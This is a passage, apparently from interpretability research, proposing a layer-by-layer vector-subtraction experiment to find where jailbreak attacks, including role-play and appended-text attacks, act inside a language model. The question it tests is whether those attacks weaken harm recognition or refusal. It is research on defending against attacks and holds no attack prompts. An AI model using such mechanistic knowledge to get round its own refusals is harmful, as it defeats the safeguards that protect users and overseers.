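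Those tokens therefore matter for role-play, though the attack may first take effect earlier, since earlier changes have to pass through those tokens to influence the answer. A cross-family version of the experiment would subtract each vector layer by layer, first only at the request's tokens and then only at the tokens before the answer. For attacks that add text after the request, the first edit would also have to cover the added text, because that text can't affect the request's own tokens. The layers should include some where harmfulness and refusal are separate, because at other layers the experiment couldn't distinguish a loss of harm recognition from a loss of refusal.
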